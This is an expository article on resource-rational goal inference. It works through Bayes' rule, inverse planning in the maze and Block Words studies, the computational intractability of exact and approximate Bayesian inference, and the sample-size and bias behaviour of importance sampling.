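# Exact Bayesian inference, sampling and the cost of thinking: a resource-rational account

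## Inferring a hidden goal when thinking has a cost

Cognitive scientists use Bayesian inference, a method of revising degrees of belief in the light of evidence, to model how people work out what they cannot observe directly, such as another person's goal. For example, an onlooker who sees a neighbour carrying a ladder across the garden has to judge whether it is for the gutters or the apple tree. Exact inference requires a calculation for every candidate explanation, and in everyday life there can be very many. Yet people answer in a second or two and are often right, which suggests that they weigh only a few explanations or settle for the one that comes to mind. Whether that is a failing or a sensible economy depends on how much effort further thought would have taken and how much it would have improved the answer. Researchers who try to quantify both call the aim resource rationality,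 the best use of limited computational resources. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, presents their work as an extension of an older programme that explained thought as a good solution to the problems people face.

### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is one possible explanation of the evidence. Before the evidence arrives, the observer already believes each hypothesis to some degree, and that degree of belief is its prior probability. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have turned up if the hypothesis were true. Its posterior probability is the degree of belief it deserves once the observer has taken the evidence into account, and "the posterior" is the whole set of these probabilities. Bayes' rule connects them:

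P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

h is the hypothesis, d is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood, and P(h | d) is the posterior. The sum in the denominator makes the posterior probabilities add to 1.

Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may turn out sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. Sunny days are the most common and fires the rarest, so the prior favours sun. Clouds are unlikely on a sunny day and about equally likely with rain or fire, so the likelihood counts against sun. Rain is the most probable because it is the only hypothesis with both a reasonably high prior and a reasonably high likelihood. The prior and likelihood are multiplied, so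 a hypothesis that is very weak on one needs a large advantage on the other.

When an observer compares just two hypotheses, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. The ratio of the posteriors is the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods, so the observer can ignore every other hypothesis. To find the absolute probability of a hypothesis, the observer has to include every rival in the sum, which accounts for much of the computation in Bayesian inference.

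Bayesian models of human thinking face an old objection. Griffiths recounts how Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people can be led to focus on the evidence in front of them and neglect base rates, which serve as priors. Defenders of the models answer that Bayes' rule describes the problem and its ideal solution, and leaves open how people get near that solution. On this reading, the posterior is a standard of comparison, and an observer who falls short of it may still be doing well given the time available.

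### Goals as explanations of actions

An observer inferring an agent's goal treats the possible goals as hypotheses and the agent's actions as evidence. The likelihood is the probability that someone with a given goal would take those actions, so the observer needs a theory of how people with goals behave. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, took their theory from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. A planner works out which actions would reach a goal, and the observer reasons backwards from the actions to the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) connects this to Bayes' rule by stating that the better an action serves the agent under a given goal, the higher the likelihood of that goal should be.

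People do not act with perfect efficiency, and a model that assumed they did would break down at the first detour. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. To allow for such behaviour they treat agents as only approximately rational. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, do the same with a formula in which the probability of an action is proportional to

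exp(−β × the cost of the cheapest route to the goal that begins with that action).

The number β sets how strictly the agent keeps to efficient routes. When β is high, wasteful moves are very unlikely, so a single move that would be wasteful for a given goal is strong evidence against that goal. When β is near zero, the agent acts almost at random whatever its goal, so its actions give little information about the goal.

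The maze experiments of Baker and colleagues illustrate what this reasoning adds. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and rated how likely each destination was when the animation paused. In one pair of animations, the dot took the same path around a wall towards B, but in one of them the wall had a gap. Participants who saw the gap gave B a much lower probability while the dot was going around the wall, presumably because an agent bound for B would have gone straight through. An observer can draw this inference only by considering a route the dot did not take and asking what a sensible agent would have done. For comparison, the researchers included a simple heuristic that took the dot's goal to be whichever destination it had most recently moved towards. An inverse-planning model, in which agents take efficient paths and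 occasionally change their goals, fitted participants' ratings best in this experiment.

Later work has tried to move beyond mazes with moving dots to situations closer to ordinary life. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, modelled people who handle blocks or cross obstacle courses. In their model, the probability of a plan falls exponentially as its cost rises, where the cost is the kinetic energy used by the body's movements. The model's predictions were closer to human judgments than those of heuristics that ignored the agent's body. The model follows the same principle as Baker and colleagues' work, with a richer account of effort.

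Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most computational models of goal inference start from a small, fixed set of goals and describe only how people rank them. The onlooker in the garden isn't given such a set.

### A worked example

The toy case below illustrates the calculation using Block Words, a game in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked participants to guess the word that someone was spelling with a stack of lettered blocks. In one of their scenarios, the agent puts block m on block f, which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". The toy case's layout and numbers are invented.

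An agent has built a tower that reads "ake" from the top down. The block f stands alone on the table, beside a pile with m on top, t in the middle and l at the bottom. The observer knows that the agent wants to spell take, make, fake or lake, and gives these words prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, perhaps because some are more common than others. Then the agent picks up m and puts it on f.

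If the goal is take, the agent has to get m out of the way and can put it on the table or on f. Neither is better, so each has a probability of 0.5. The probabilities are the same for lake, which requires the agent to move both m and t. Putting m on f is a mistake if the goal is make or fake, and its likelihood is 0.05 under each. An agent spelling make would have put m straight on the tower, and one spelling fake has just covered f, the block needed next.

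The figure of 0.05 is about what the formula with β would give. If each move costs 1 and an agent spelling make chooses only between putting m on the tower and parking it on f first, then with β at about 2.9 the agent parks it 5 per cent of the time. An agent spelling fake loses two moves by the same action, so a strict calculation would put that likelihood near 0.003. Using 0.05 instead makes little difference, since the stricter value would raise the posterior of take only from 0.73 to 0.75.

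Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to 0.275. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior.

| Word | Prior | Likelihood of "m on f" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Guess from "ake" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| make | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| fake | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
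| lake | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

*Make* drops from the second most probable word to the third. The move is equally likely whether the goal is *take* or *lake*, so *take* stays four times as probable as *lake*. Both become more probable at the expense of the other two words, and the probability of *lake* nearly doubles.

The last column shows the guesses of an observer who doesn't consider whether the move made sense. This observer sees "ake" on the tower and completes it with whatever word comes to mind, in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A procedure like this, which uses little computation to suggest hypotheses from surface cues, is called a proposal. Putting m on f doesn't change the tower, so the proposal's suggestions don't change either. The proposal still gives make and fake a combined probability of 0.5, while the posterior gives them 0.09.

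### Three ways to answer, and what they cost

The observer could go through the whole table, which is exact inference. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes this as enumerating all the hypotheses every time new data arrive. Exact inference gives the same answer however often the observer repeats it.

The observer could instead work with samples, each a hypothesis drawn at random that stands in for part of the posterior. Someone who draws a single sample from the posterior in the table will answer "take" about 73 times in 100, "lake" about 18 times, and a word that the last move made very improbable the other nine times. More samples make the answer steadier. Some samples will repeat a word, and the observer has to keep in mind only the distinct words, the tracked hypotheses. It is hard, though, to draw samples from a posterior that one has not worked out. Vul and colleagues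 assume that people can do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build a mechanism in which a proposal generates candidate words and inverse planning then checks each one against the agent's moves.

The observer could also skip the check and answer with what the proposal suggests. The last column shows the results of this proposal-only guessing.

With only four candidate words, the differences in effort hardly matter. In Block Words itself, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which usually meant hundreds of candidates. For each one, an exact observer has to imagine, move by move, how someone with that goal would have built the tower, and this takes far more work than the multiplication that follows. Checking one sampled word takes the same kind of planning, but only for that word. Proposing a word takes just a glance at the blocks and some familiarity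 with English spelling.

Each of these computations has a cognitive cost, in time, effort, or the reward the observer could have earned by doing something else. This is true of small decisions as well as hard ones. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a customer deciding whether to buy popcorn at the cinema, who might remember the last bucket, imagine the wait in line, or compare the price with last time. Any of these could change the decision, but all of them take time and effort. Vul and colleagues imagine a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Stopping at the junction for several hours to consider every possible state of the traffic would be absurd, and turning at random seems almost as foolish. There is some evidence that people do take the cost of thinking into account. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects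 the Value of Computation* analyses a large set of online games and concludes that the time players spend on a move reflects both the benefit of thinking and the cost of the time.

The observer of the blocks therefore has to decide how many hypotheses to track. An observer who tracks only "take" avoids three-quarters of the planning but has no answer ready if the word is "lake", which has a probability of 0.18. One who tracks all four words does half of the planning for "make" and "fake", which end up with a combined probability of 0.09. It would be best to track only "take" and "lake", but the observer has to plan for all four words to find out that these are the right two.

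The observer also has to decide whether to check the hypotheses at all. In the example, "take" ranks first in both the proposal and the posterior, so an observer who has to name one word and picks the likeliest gains nothing by checking. If the priors of "take" and "make" were swapped, the proposal would put "make" first, at 0.4, but the posterior would give it only 0.09 and "take" 0.65, so an observer who skipped the check would probably be wrong. Observers can't tell in advance which case they are in, so the decision has to depend on how often checking changes the answer, what a right answer is worth, and how much computation a round of inverse planning takes.

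## What exact inference costs, and whether approximation escapes the cost

Exact inference works by enumeration. The observer imagines the planning behind every goal on the list, one move at a time, so a longer list takes more computation.

### The cost of enumeration

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write G for the number of possible goals, T for the number of observed moves, and B for the planning budget, which is the largest number of search steps that the imagined planner takes before each move. One goal at one move costs up to B steps. The same goal over the whole episode costs up to B × T, and all the goals together cost up to

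G × B × T.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set B to 100 in Block Words. At that budget, following one word through ten moves takes up to 1,000 search steps, and following 800 words takes up to 800,000.

The budget B hides the fact that planning is often intractable. An observer who had to work out the agent's best route each time might never get past the first goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents plan only a little at a time, so the observer has to simulate only a little planning. Their inference is exact over goals, since it weighs every one, but it treats the agent as a limited planner.

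Doubling the number of goals only doubles the work, which computer science usually counts as efficient, but G can be very large. In Block Words, 9 to 11 blocks spell between 150 and 800 English words, and the number is that low largely because only English words count. Nine blocks with different letters can make more than 600,000 strings of three to eight letters, and eleven can make about 8.7 million.

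Many everyday goals have no dictionary to limit them. A neighbour who is out on errands may or may not want to post a letter, buy bread or return a library book. Ten possible errands make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. The cost of enumeration is still proportional to G, but G now doubles with every errand. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare this kind of growth with a cost that rises as the square of the problem's size, for a machine that takes a hundred steps per millisecond:

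| Size of the problem, n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

### The argument from intractability

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem is tractable. Almost all computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

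Critics of Bayesian models argue that people don't do exact Bayesian inference, because it is intractable in general. They point out that people work out one another's goals quickly, and that because brains have limited resources, anything they do quickly must be tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who rejects NP-hard models of cognition on these grounds.

The premise about speed is easy to accept for familiar scenes, which supply most of the everyday evidence. The fact that neurons work in parallel does little to weaken the premise about brains, because a hundred billion workers sharing the largest problem in the table perfectly would still take four million years. The premise about intractability is a theorem, provided that P and NP differ. Gregory Cooper proved it in 1990 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables depend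 directly on which others, and a table of probabilities for each variable.

Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, which means that no algorithm is fast on every possible input unless P equals NP. Some algorithm may still be fast on the inputs that people meet. The argument therefore rules out a mind that performs exact inference quickly on every problem, but it applies to daily life only if people meet the hard problems there.

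### Why approximating is not enough

Many Bayesian modellers accept the argument and reply that people only approximate the posterior, for example by sampling. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation is usually intractable too. Their example is finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of true-or-false hypotheses, some observations and a network that connects them. The output is the combination of true and false hypotheses that the observations make most probable, which in the neighbour's case is the most likely set of errands.

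Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Finding one whose probability is at least q is also NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1, so lowering the threshold to 1 per cent doesn't make the problem tractable. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that computing probabilities in these networks is intractable in general, both exactly and by sampling.

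A sampling algorithm can still be quick and accurate on some inputs. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these are the inputs for which the computation is tractable, and that they are only some of the inputs the model covers. A modeller who tests an algorithm on a few small problems may never encounter the others.

Defenders of approximation can answer that people also fail on hard problems, so a fast method that sometimes goes badly wrong may describe people well. The theorems don't contradict this, since they concern methods with a guarantee on every input. But these defenders can then no longer claim that people come close to the posterior wherever the model applies, and they have to specify the problems on which people do.

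### What makes goal inference easy

Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for restrictions on the input that make the problem tractable, and then asking whether people's surroundings satisfy them. A common restriction is on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and the number rises as exact inference has to handle more variables together. If treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values, exact inference is tractable, and there is no need to approximate.

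The models that Baker and colleagues used for their maze experiments pass this test. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues consider three of them in the supplementary material for *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*: one where the agent has a single fixed goal, one where the goal can change, and one where the agent pursues subgoals of a larger goal. Their treewidth is at most 6 however many moves the observer sees, so all three are tractable. The proof takes the probability of each action as given, so it leaves out the computation the observer needs to simulate the agent's planning.

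The problem becomes NP-hard when an agent can pursue many goals at once. Blokpoel and colleagues prove this with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is false". Blokpoel and colleagues create a goal for each variable, which the agent may or may not have, and an action for each condition, which the agent takes exactly when its goals meet that condition. If an observer sees the agent take all the actions, the agent's goals must meet every condition, so an observer who can always find the most probable combination of goals can also solve 3-SAT.

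Inference remains hard even if the observer sees only one action, because a single action can encode the whole formula. The proof uses only goals that are either present or absent, so it doesn't depend on goals having many possible values. Inference becomes tractable if each goal has few possible values and either the agent has only a few goals at a time or the best explanation is very probable.

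That proviso matters for open-ended inference. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, studied which combinations of restrictions make goal inference tractable. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary, limiting the number of options for each goal is enough if the number of simultaneous goals is also limited or the best explanation is highly probable. Limiting the number of goals but not the options isn't enough, even if the observer also sees few actions and each action has few alternatives. Three simultaneous goals with 800 options each make 512 million combinations.

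Every tractability result that Zeppi and Blokpoel list requires that the observer consider only a few possible goals. They were examining the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's idea that imitation, teaching and social norms make people similar enough to understand easily. They found that such processes could plausibly reduce the number of goals a person pursues at once, or make behaviour less ambiguous, but they knew of none that would reduce the number of possible goals the observer has to consider. An observer could consider only the relevant goals, but then the theory has to explain how the observer identifies them.

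Restricted structure answers the intractability argument better than approximation alone does, because it identifies the conditions under which inference can be fast. It also makes the theory testable. If people infer others' goals quickly because others usually pursue few goals with few options, they should become slow or inaccurate when someone pursues many goals at once and each action fits several of them.

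### When the observer only has to act

An observer may not need the posterior itself to make a decision. The better choice about whether to hold the gate open for the neighbour depends only on which side of some threshold the posterior falls. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) proves that determining this is, in general, no easier than computing the posterior.

Liu's decision maker faces a small, fixed set of possible states of the world and a small, fixed set of actions, and knows the prior and the payoffs. The evidence is a signal. The decision maker knows exactly how the process that produces the signal works, as a regulator may know how a drug trial turns a drug's safety into a test result, but has no table of likelihoods. It is easy to run the process once by choosing a state and some random bits and seeing what signal results. But to find the likelihood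 of a signal, the decision maker may have to count how many settings of the random bits would have produced it, and 50 random bits have about 10¹⁵ settings.

Liu shows that, assuming P ≠ PP, no single polynomial-time rule can pick the best action for every process and every signal unless one action is best in every state. In that case, the rule can ignore the signal. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of the possible settings of a formula's variables make the formula true. Assuming P ≠ PP is safer than assuming P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PP.

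The proof turns that majority question into a decision. When no action is best in every state, there must be a belief at which the best action switches from one to another. Liu picks two nearby beliefs with this switching point exactly halfway between them. The process draws a random setting of the formula's variables, then emits a signal with probabilities that depend on whether the setting satisfies the formula. Liu chooses these probabilities so that the posterior after the signal lies between the two beliefs, at a distance from the first proportional to the share of settings that satisfy the formula. If the share is above one half, the posterior is past the switching point and the second action is best; otherwise the first action is best. (A small adjustment to the formula rules out a tie.) Anyone who always chooses the best action therefore answers the majority question, even without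 computing the share.

The construction needs only two possible signals, so the difficulty doesn't come from the amount of evidence. It might come from requiring an optimal choice every time, since the posterior can be extremely close to the switching point. Liu therefore asks only for a rule that earns at least some fraction of the best possible expected payoff after every signal.

An example that Liu uses elsewhere in the paper gives a sense of the result. There are two equally likely states and the decision maker guesses which one holds, earning 1 for a right guess and ½ for a wrong one. Someone who always gives the same answer is sure of at least half of the best payoff, whatever the signal. No deterministic polynomial-time rule can guarantee any more than that for every process and every signal, unless P equals NP. (Tossing a coin raises the guarantee to three-quarters in expectation,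 and the barrier then stands at that level under the closely related assumption that RP, a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms, differs from NP.)

The proof relies on the rule not being allowed to fail on any signal. Liu assigns a formula to each state and has the process emit the signal in that state only when a random setting of the variables satisfies the state's formula. If just one formula is satisfiable, the signal reveals the state with certainty. So if the rule responds with an action that would be too poor in some state, that state's formula can't be the only satisfiable one and can safely be discarded. By repeatedly splitting a large formula into smaller ones and discarding some this way, one could quickly determine whether the large formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-hard problem.

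Judging an observer by average performance seems fairer, because a few baffling signals then do little harm. In the guessing example, giving the same answer every time earns three-quarters of the best possible average payoff when the signal reveals the state. Liu proves that, if BPP ≠ SZK, no polynomial-time rule can guarantee a larger share of the best achievable average for every process, even if the rule may use randomness and occasionally fail. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. BPP contains the problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with a small chance of error. One of the hardest problems in SZK is telling whether two random processes have nearly the same outputs or very different ones. Liu uses two such processes to encode the state in the signal. If their outputs are very different, a rule with the larger guarantee must earn a high average payoff. If their outputs are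 nearly the same, no rule can, so measuring the rule's payoff would show which case holds.

Here, at last, a restriction helps. Suppose the number of possible signals, K, is small, in the sense that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the process's description. The decision maker can then simulate the process many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and use the counts in place of the unknown likelihoods. (These samples are simulated pieces of evidence, whereas an observer who samples goals draws hypotheses.) The number of simulations needed per state is proportional to

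(K + log(1/δ)) ÷ (1 − c)²,

where c is the fraction of the best average payoff that the decision maker wants and δ is the acceptable chance of falling short. With Liu's full formula for the guessing example, 10 possible signals call for about 1,900 simulations per state to secure 90 per cent of the best payoff with 95 per cent confidence, and 1,000 signals call for about 124,000. Liu proves that, up to a constant factor, no method of this kind can manage with fewer in the worst case. Whether a deterministic rule could do as well when signals are few is an open question, and Liu expects that one could.

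These worst-case theorems show that every fast rule fails on some process, but Liu adds that many particular processes may be easy, for instance because the decision maker can calculate the likelihoods. In Block Words the observer can do so, because the formula with β gives the probability of each move once the observer has done the planning. Ten moves with five options each make nearly ten million possible sequences, any of which could be the signal, but the observer does not need to simulate them, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of goals.

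### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm has to be. For a long time many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that for any algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n.

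In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that it is false. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) gives the new running time as 2 to a power of order n × log log n ÷ √(log n). The saving is slight at any practical size. For a formula with a million variables, the factor multiplying n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, although the omitted constant also matters. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

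Most of the results above are therefore unaffected, because the NP-hardness proofs for exact inference, for the most probable explanation and for many simultaneous goals don't use the hypothesis, and neither do Liu's theorems. A well-known result about treewidth does depend on it. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, small treewidth is necessary for efficient inference by an algorithm that has to accept arbitrary networks and probabilities. Kwisthout (2015) extended the result to MAP, a related problem in which the observer wants the most probable values of only some of the variables.

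With the hypothesis gone, those proofs no longer establish that small treewidth is the only restriction on a network's shape that would do. Small treewidth is still sufficient, because that result rests on actual algorithms. A modeller who wants to explain fast goal inference may now look for other restrictions without contradicting a theorem, but the loss of the hypothesis doesn't automatically give anyone a faster inference algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) illustrates why, using problems whose solutions have to form a connected network. Translating them into 3-SAT in the natural way adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

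The treewidth result may be recoverable in a weaker form. One possibility is to reinterpret it, as *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* does with a bound of its own that relied on the hypothesis. The paper now takes that bound to show that any improvement on it would give a 3-SAT algorithm even faster than the new ones. Another possibility is to use an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) describes as still plausible. It holds that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in about 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict it because they don't save a fixed power in the exponent, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out. Anyone who wants to maintain that fast inference requires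 small treewidth would have to rework the proof from an assumption of this kind.

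## Sampling: variance, missed hypotheses and how many to track

An observer who samples can choose how much computation to do, but may make errors that exact inference rules out. The size of these errors depends on how many samples the observer takes and where they come from. Vul and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that people can sample directly from the posterior.

### Drawing from the posterior

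Suppose an observer draws N independent samples from the posterior and estimates the probability of a word by its share of the samples. Score each sample 1 if it is "take" and 0 if it is anything else, and let p be the true posterior probability of "take". The average score is p. The average squared score is also p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance of one score is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of N scores has variance N × p(1 − p), and dividing the total by N divides its variance by N². The estimate therefore has variance p(1 − p) ÷ N. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is

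√(p(1 − p) ÷ N).

In the four-word example, "take" has a posterior probability of 0.73. The standard error of the sampling estimate is 0.31 with 2 samples, 0.14 with 10 and 0.06 with 50. Two samples can only give an estimate of 0, ½ or 1, and 7 per cent of the time neither is "take". Halving the error requires four times as many samples, and an error of one percentage point requires about 2,000.

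The standard error doesn't depend on the number of possible goals, so 50 samples estimate a probability of 0.73 equally well whether there are four candidate words or 800. This is the main attraction of sampling over enumeration. The relative error is larger for improbable hypotheses. For "fake", at 0.036, the standard error with 50 samples is 0.026, nearly three-quarters of the probability itself. A few samples are usually enough to identify a clear favourite, but they give a poor estimate of an unlikely hypothesis's probability.

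### Weighting samples from a proposal

Importance sampling doesn't require draws from the posterior. The observer draws words from a proposal instead, which assigns each word h a probability Q(h), and gives each sampled word an importance weight:

w(h) = P(h) × P(d | h) ÷ Q(h).

The numerator is the product of prior and likelihood from Bayes' rule, and the observer can compute it by inverse planning for the sampled word alone. Dividing by Q(h) corrects for how readily the word came to mind. In the example, the proposal based on "ake" happens to match the prior, so the two cancel and the weight equals the likelihood, which is 0.5 for "take" and "lake" and 0.05 for "make" and "fake". If "lake" came to mind twice as often, its weight would fall to 0.25.

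Bayes' rule turns weights into probabilities by dividing them by their total, 0.275 here, but finding that total requires the whole table. The usual alternative is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the sample. As *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) notes, this makes the estimate biased, meaning that its average over many runs differs from the true value.

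The bias is easiest to see with one sample, whose normalized weight is always 1. An observer who proposes "make" and finds that it explains the last move badly still answers "make", because there is no other sample to compare it with. One weighted sample therefore produces the same answers as proposal-only guessing, and the planning used to weight it is wasted. With two samples, a word that fits the moves can outweigh one that doesn't.

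The table shows this for "take", whose true probability is 0.727. The last two columns give the chance that the proposal never suggests a given word.

| Samples | Standard error, drawing from the posterior | Average estimate, weighted proposals | Standard deviation, weighted proposals | "Take" never proposed | "Lake" never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
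| 2 | 0.31 | 0.564 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.713 | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.725 | 0.08 | less than 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 |

With few samples, the average estimate is biased toward the proposal and lies between the proposal's 0.4 and the posterior's 0.727. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), as the number of samples N grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N² but the variance only in proportion to 1/N, so with many samples nearly all of the error is variance.

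Weighted proposals also vary more from run to run than draws from the posterior. When the proposal is the prior, as here, *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the variance for large N as 1/N times the average, over proposed hypotheses, of

[P(h | d) ÷ Q(h)]² × (the hypothesis's score − the true probability)².

For "take" the average is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for p(1 − p), so the observer needs about 42 per cent more samples to be as precise as if it sampled directly from the posterior. If the proposal were identical to the posterior, the ratio would be 1 throughout and the formula would reduce to p(1 − p).

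### Missed hypotheses

If the proposal suggests a word with probability q, one draw misses the word with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^N.

For "take", where q is 0.4, six proposals bring this chance below 5 per cent. For "lake", where q is 0.1, it takes 29.

Missing a hypothesis contributes to both variance and bias, but it is a different problem from either. Two draws from the posterior miss "lake" 67 per cent of the time, yet the estimate is unbiased because the runs that include "lake" overestimate its probability by enough to compensate. Estimates can also vary little between runs when every run misses the correct hypothesis. Suppose the observer did not know that the word had to end in "ake", and the agent had stacked those blocks only to reach the ones beneath, on the way to spelling "metal". A proposal that only completes the visible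 tower gives "metal" a probability of zero, so every run misses it, and with many samples the runs agree closely on the wrong answer.

As a safeguard, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) builds a "defensive" proposal by mixing a small share of draws from a second, fixed distribution into the main one. An observer might complete the tower nine times in ten and, the tenth time, pick at random any English word the blocks can spell. If there are 800 such words, each has about a one in 8,000 chance of turning up per draw, and after 8,000 draws the observer would still miss a given word 37 per cent of the time. The mixture guarantees that the observer will eventually draw every word, but on its own it takes more computation than enumeration.

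Sampling from a proposal can also work worse than sampling from the original distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that importance sampling can fail where plain sampling succeeds if the proposal makes the event of interest much rarer. For example, suppose a word has a prior of 0.01, but a proposal based on surface cues produces it only once in 10,000 draws. A thousand draws from the prior would almost certainly include the word, but a thousand draws from the proposal would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

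### How many proposals are enough

How many samples the observer needs depends on how far the proposal is from the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = the sum of P(h | d) × ln[P(h | d) ÷ Q(h)] over every hypothesis h.

L is zero when the proposal matches the posterior, and large when the proposal rarely generates the hypotheses with high posterior probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm in the formula doesn't vary much from one likely hypothesis to another. A much smaller sample usually misses the hypotheses with high posterior probability. Normalising the weights then divides all the probability among the hypotheses that were sampled, so the observer can be certain that the answer lies in a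 group with almost no posterior probability.

In the four-word example e^L is about 1.5, so the theorem is of little use there, and the neighbour with thirty possible errands is a better test. Suppose the proposal tosses a fair coin for each errand, while the evidence makes the observer 90 per cent sure about each. Every errand then adds 0.37 to L and multiplies the required number of samples by about 1.45. Ten errands need about 40 samples. Thirty need about 62,000, give or take a factor of 40 because the logarithm varies widely. (An observer could treat unrelated errands one at a time, so this calculation only illustrates the growth.) Sampling takes far less computation than enumerating a billion combinations, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of errands unless the proposal improves. This agrees with the objection of Kwisthout and colleagues that approximation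 doesn't remove intractability.

Stronger evidence makes the prior a worse proposal distribution. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how the posterior moves away from the proposal as observations become less noisy, the prior becomes vaguer or the problem gains dimensions. In goal inference, a high β makes observations less noisy, so an observer who proposes goals from the prior needs more samples to use the evidence in a careful planner's moves.

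An older rule sets the number of samples by the variance of the weights. For the thirty errands it gives about 2.8 million samples instead of 62,000, and Chatterjee and Diaconis consider such figures needlessly large. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains how both figures can be right, because rare, enormous errors can make the mean squared error infinite while the average absolute error stays moderate. With normalised weights, an estimated probability is never off by more than 1, so the smaller figure seems the better guide for an observer who is judging goals.

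In work on the probability of rare events, Beh and colleagues later proved an exact condition for the estimate to converge to the true value. For nearly every hypothesis drawn from the target distribution, the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability must be negligible compared with N, the number of samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a threshold based on it can be too high when a few hypotheses have extreme ratios.

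Unfortunately, the observer can't compute L without knowing the posterior. A common substitute is the effective sample size, which estimates how many draws from the posterior the weighted samples are worth. *Variance Reduction of Resampling for Sequential Monte Carlo* (2023) gives the formula

1 ÷ (the sum of the squared normalised weights).

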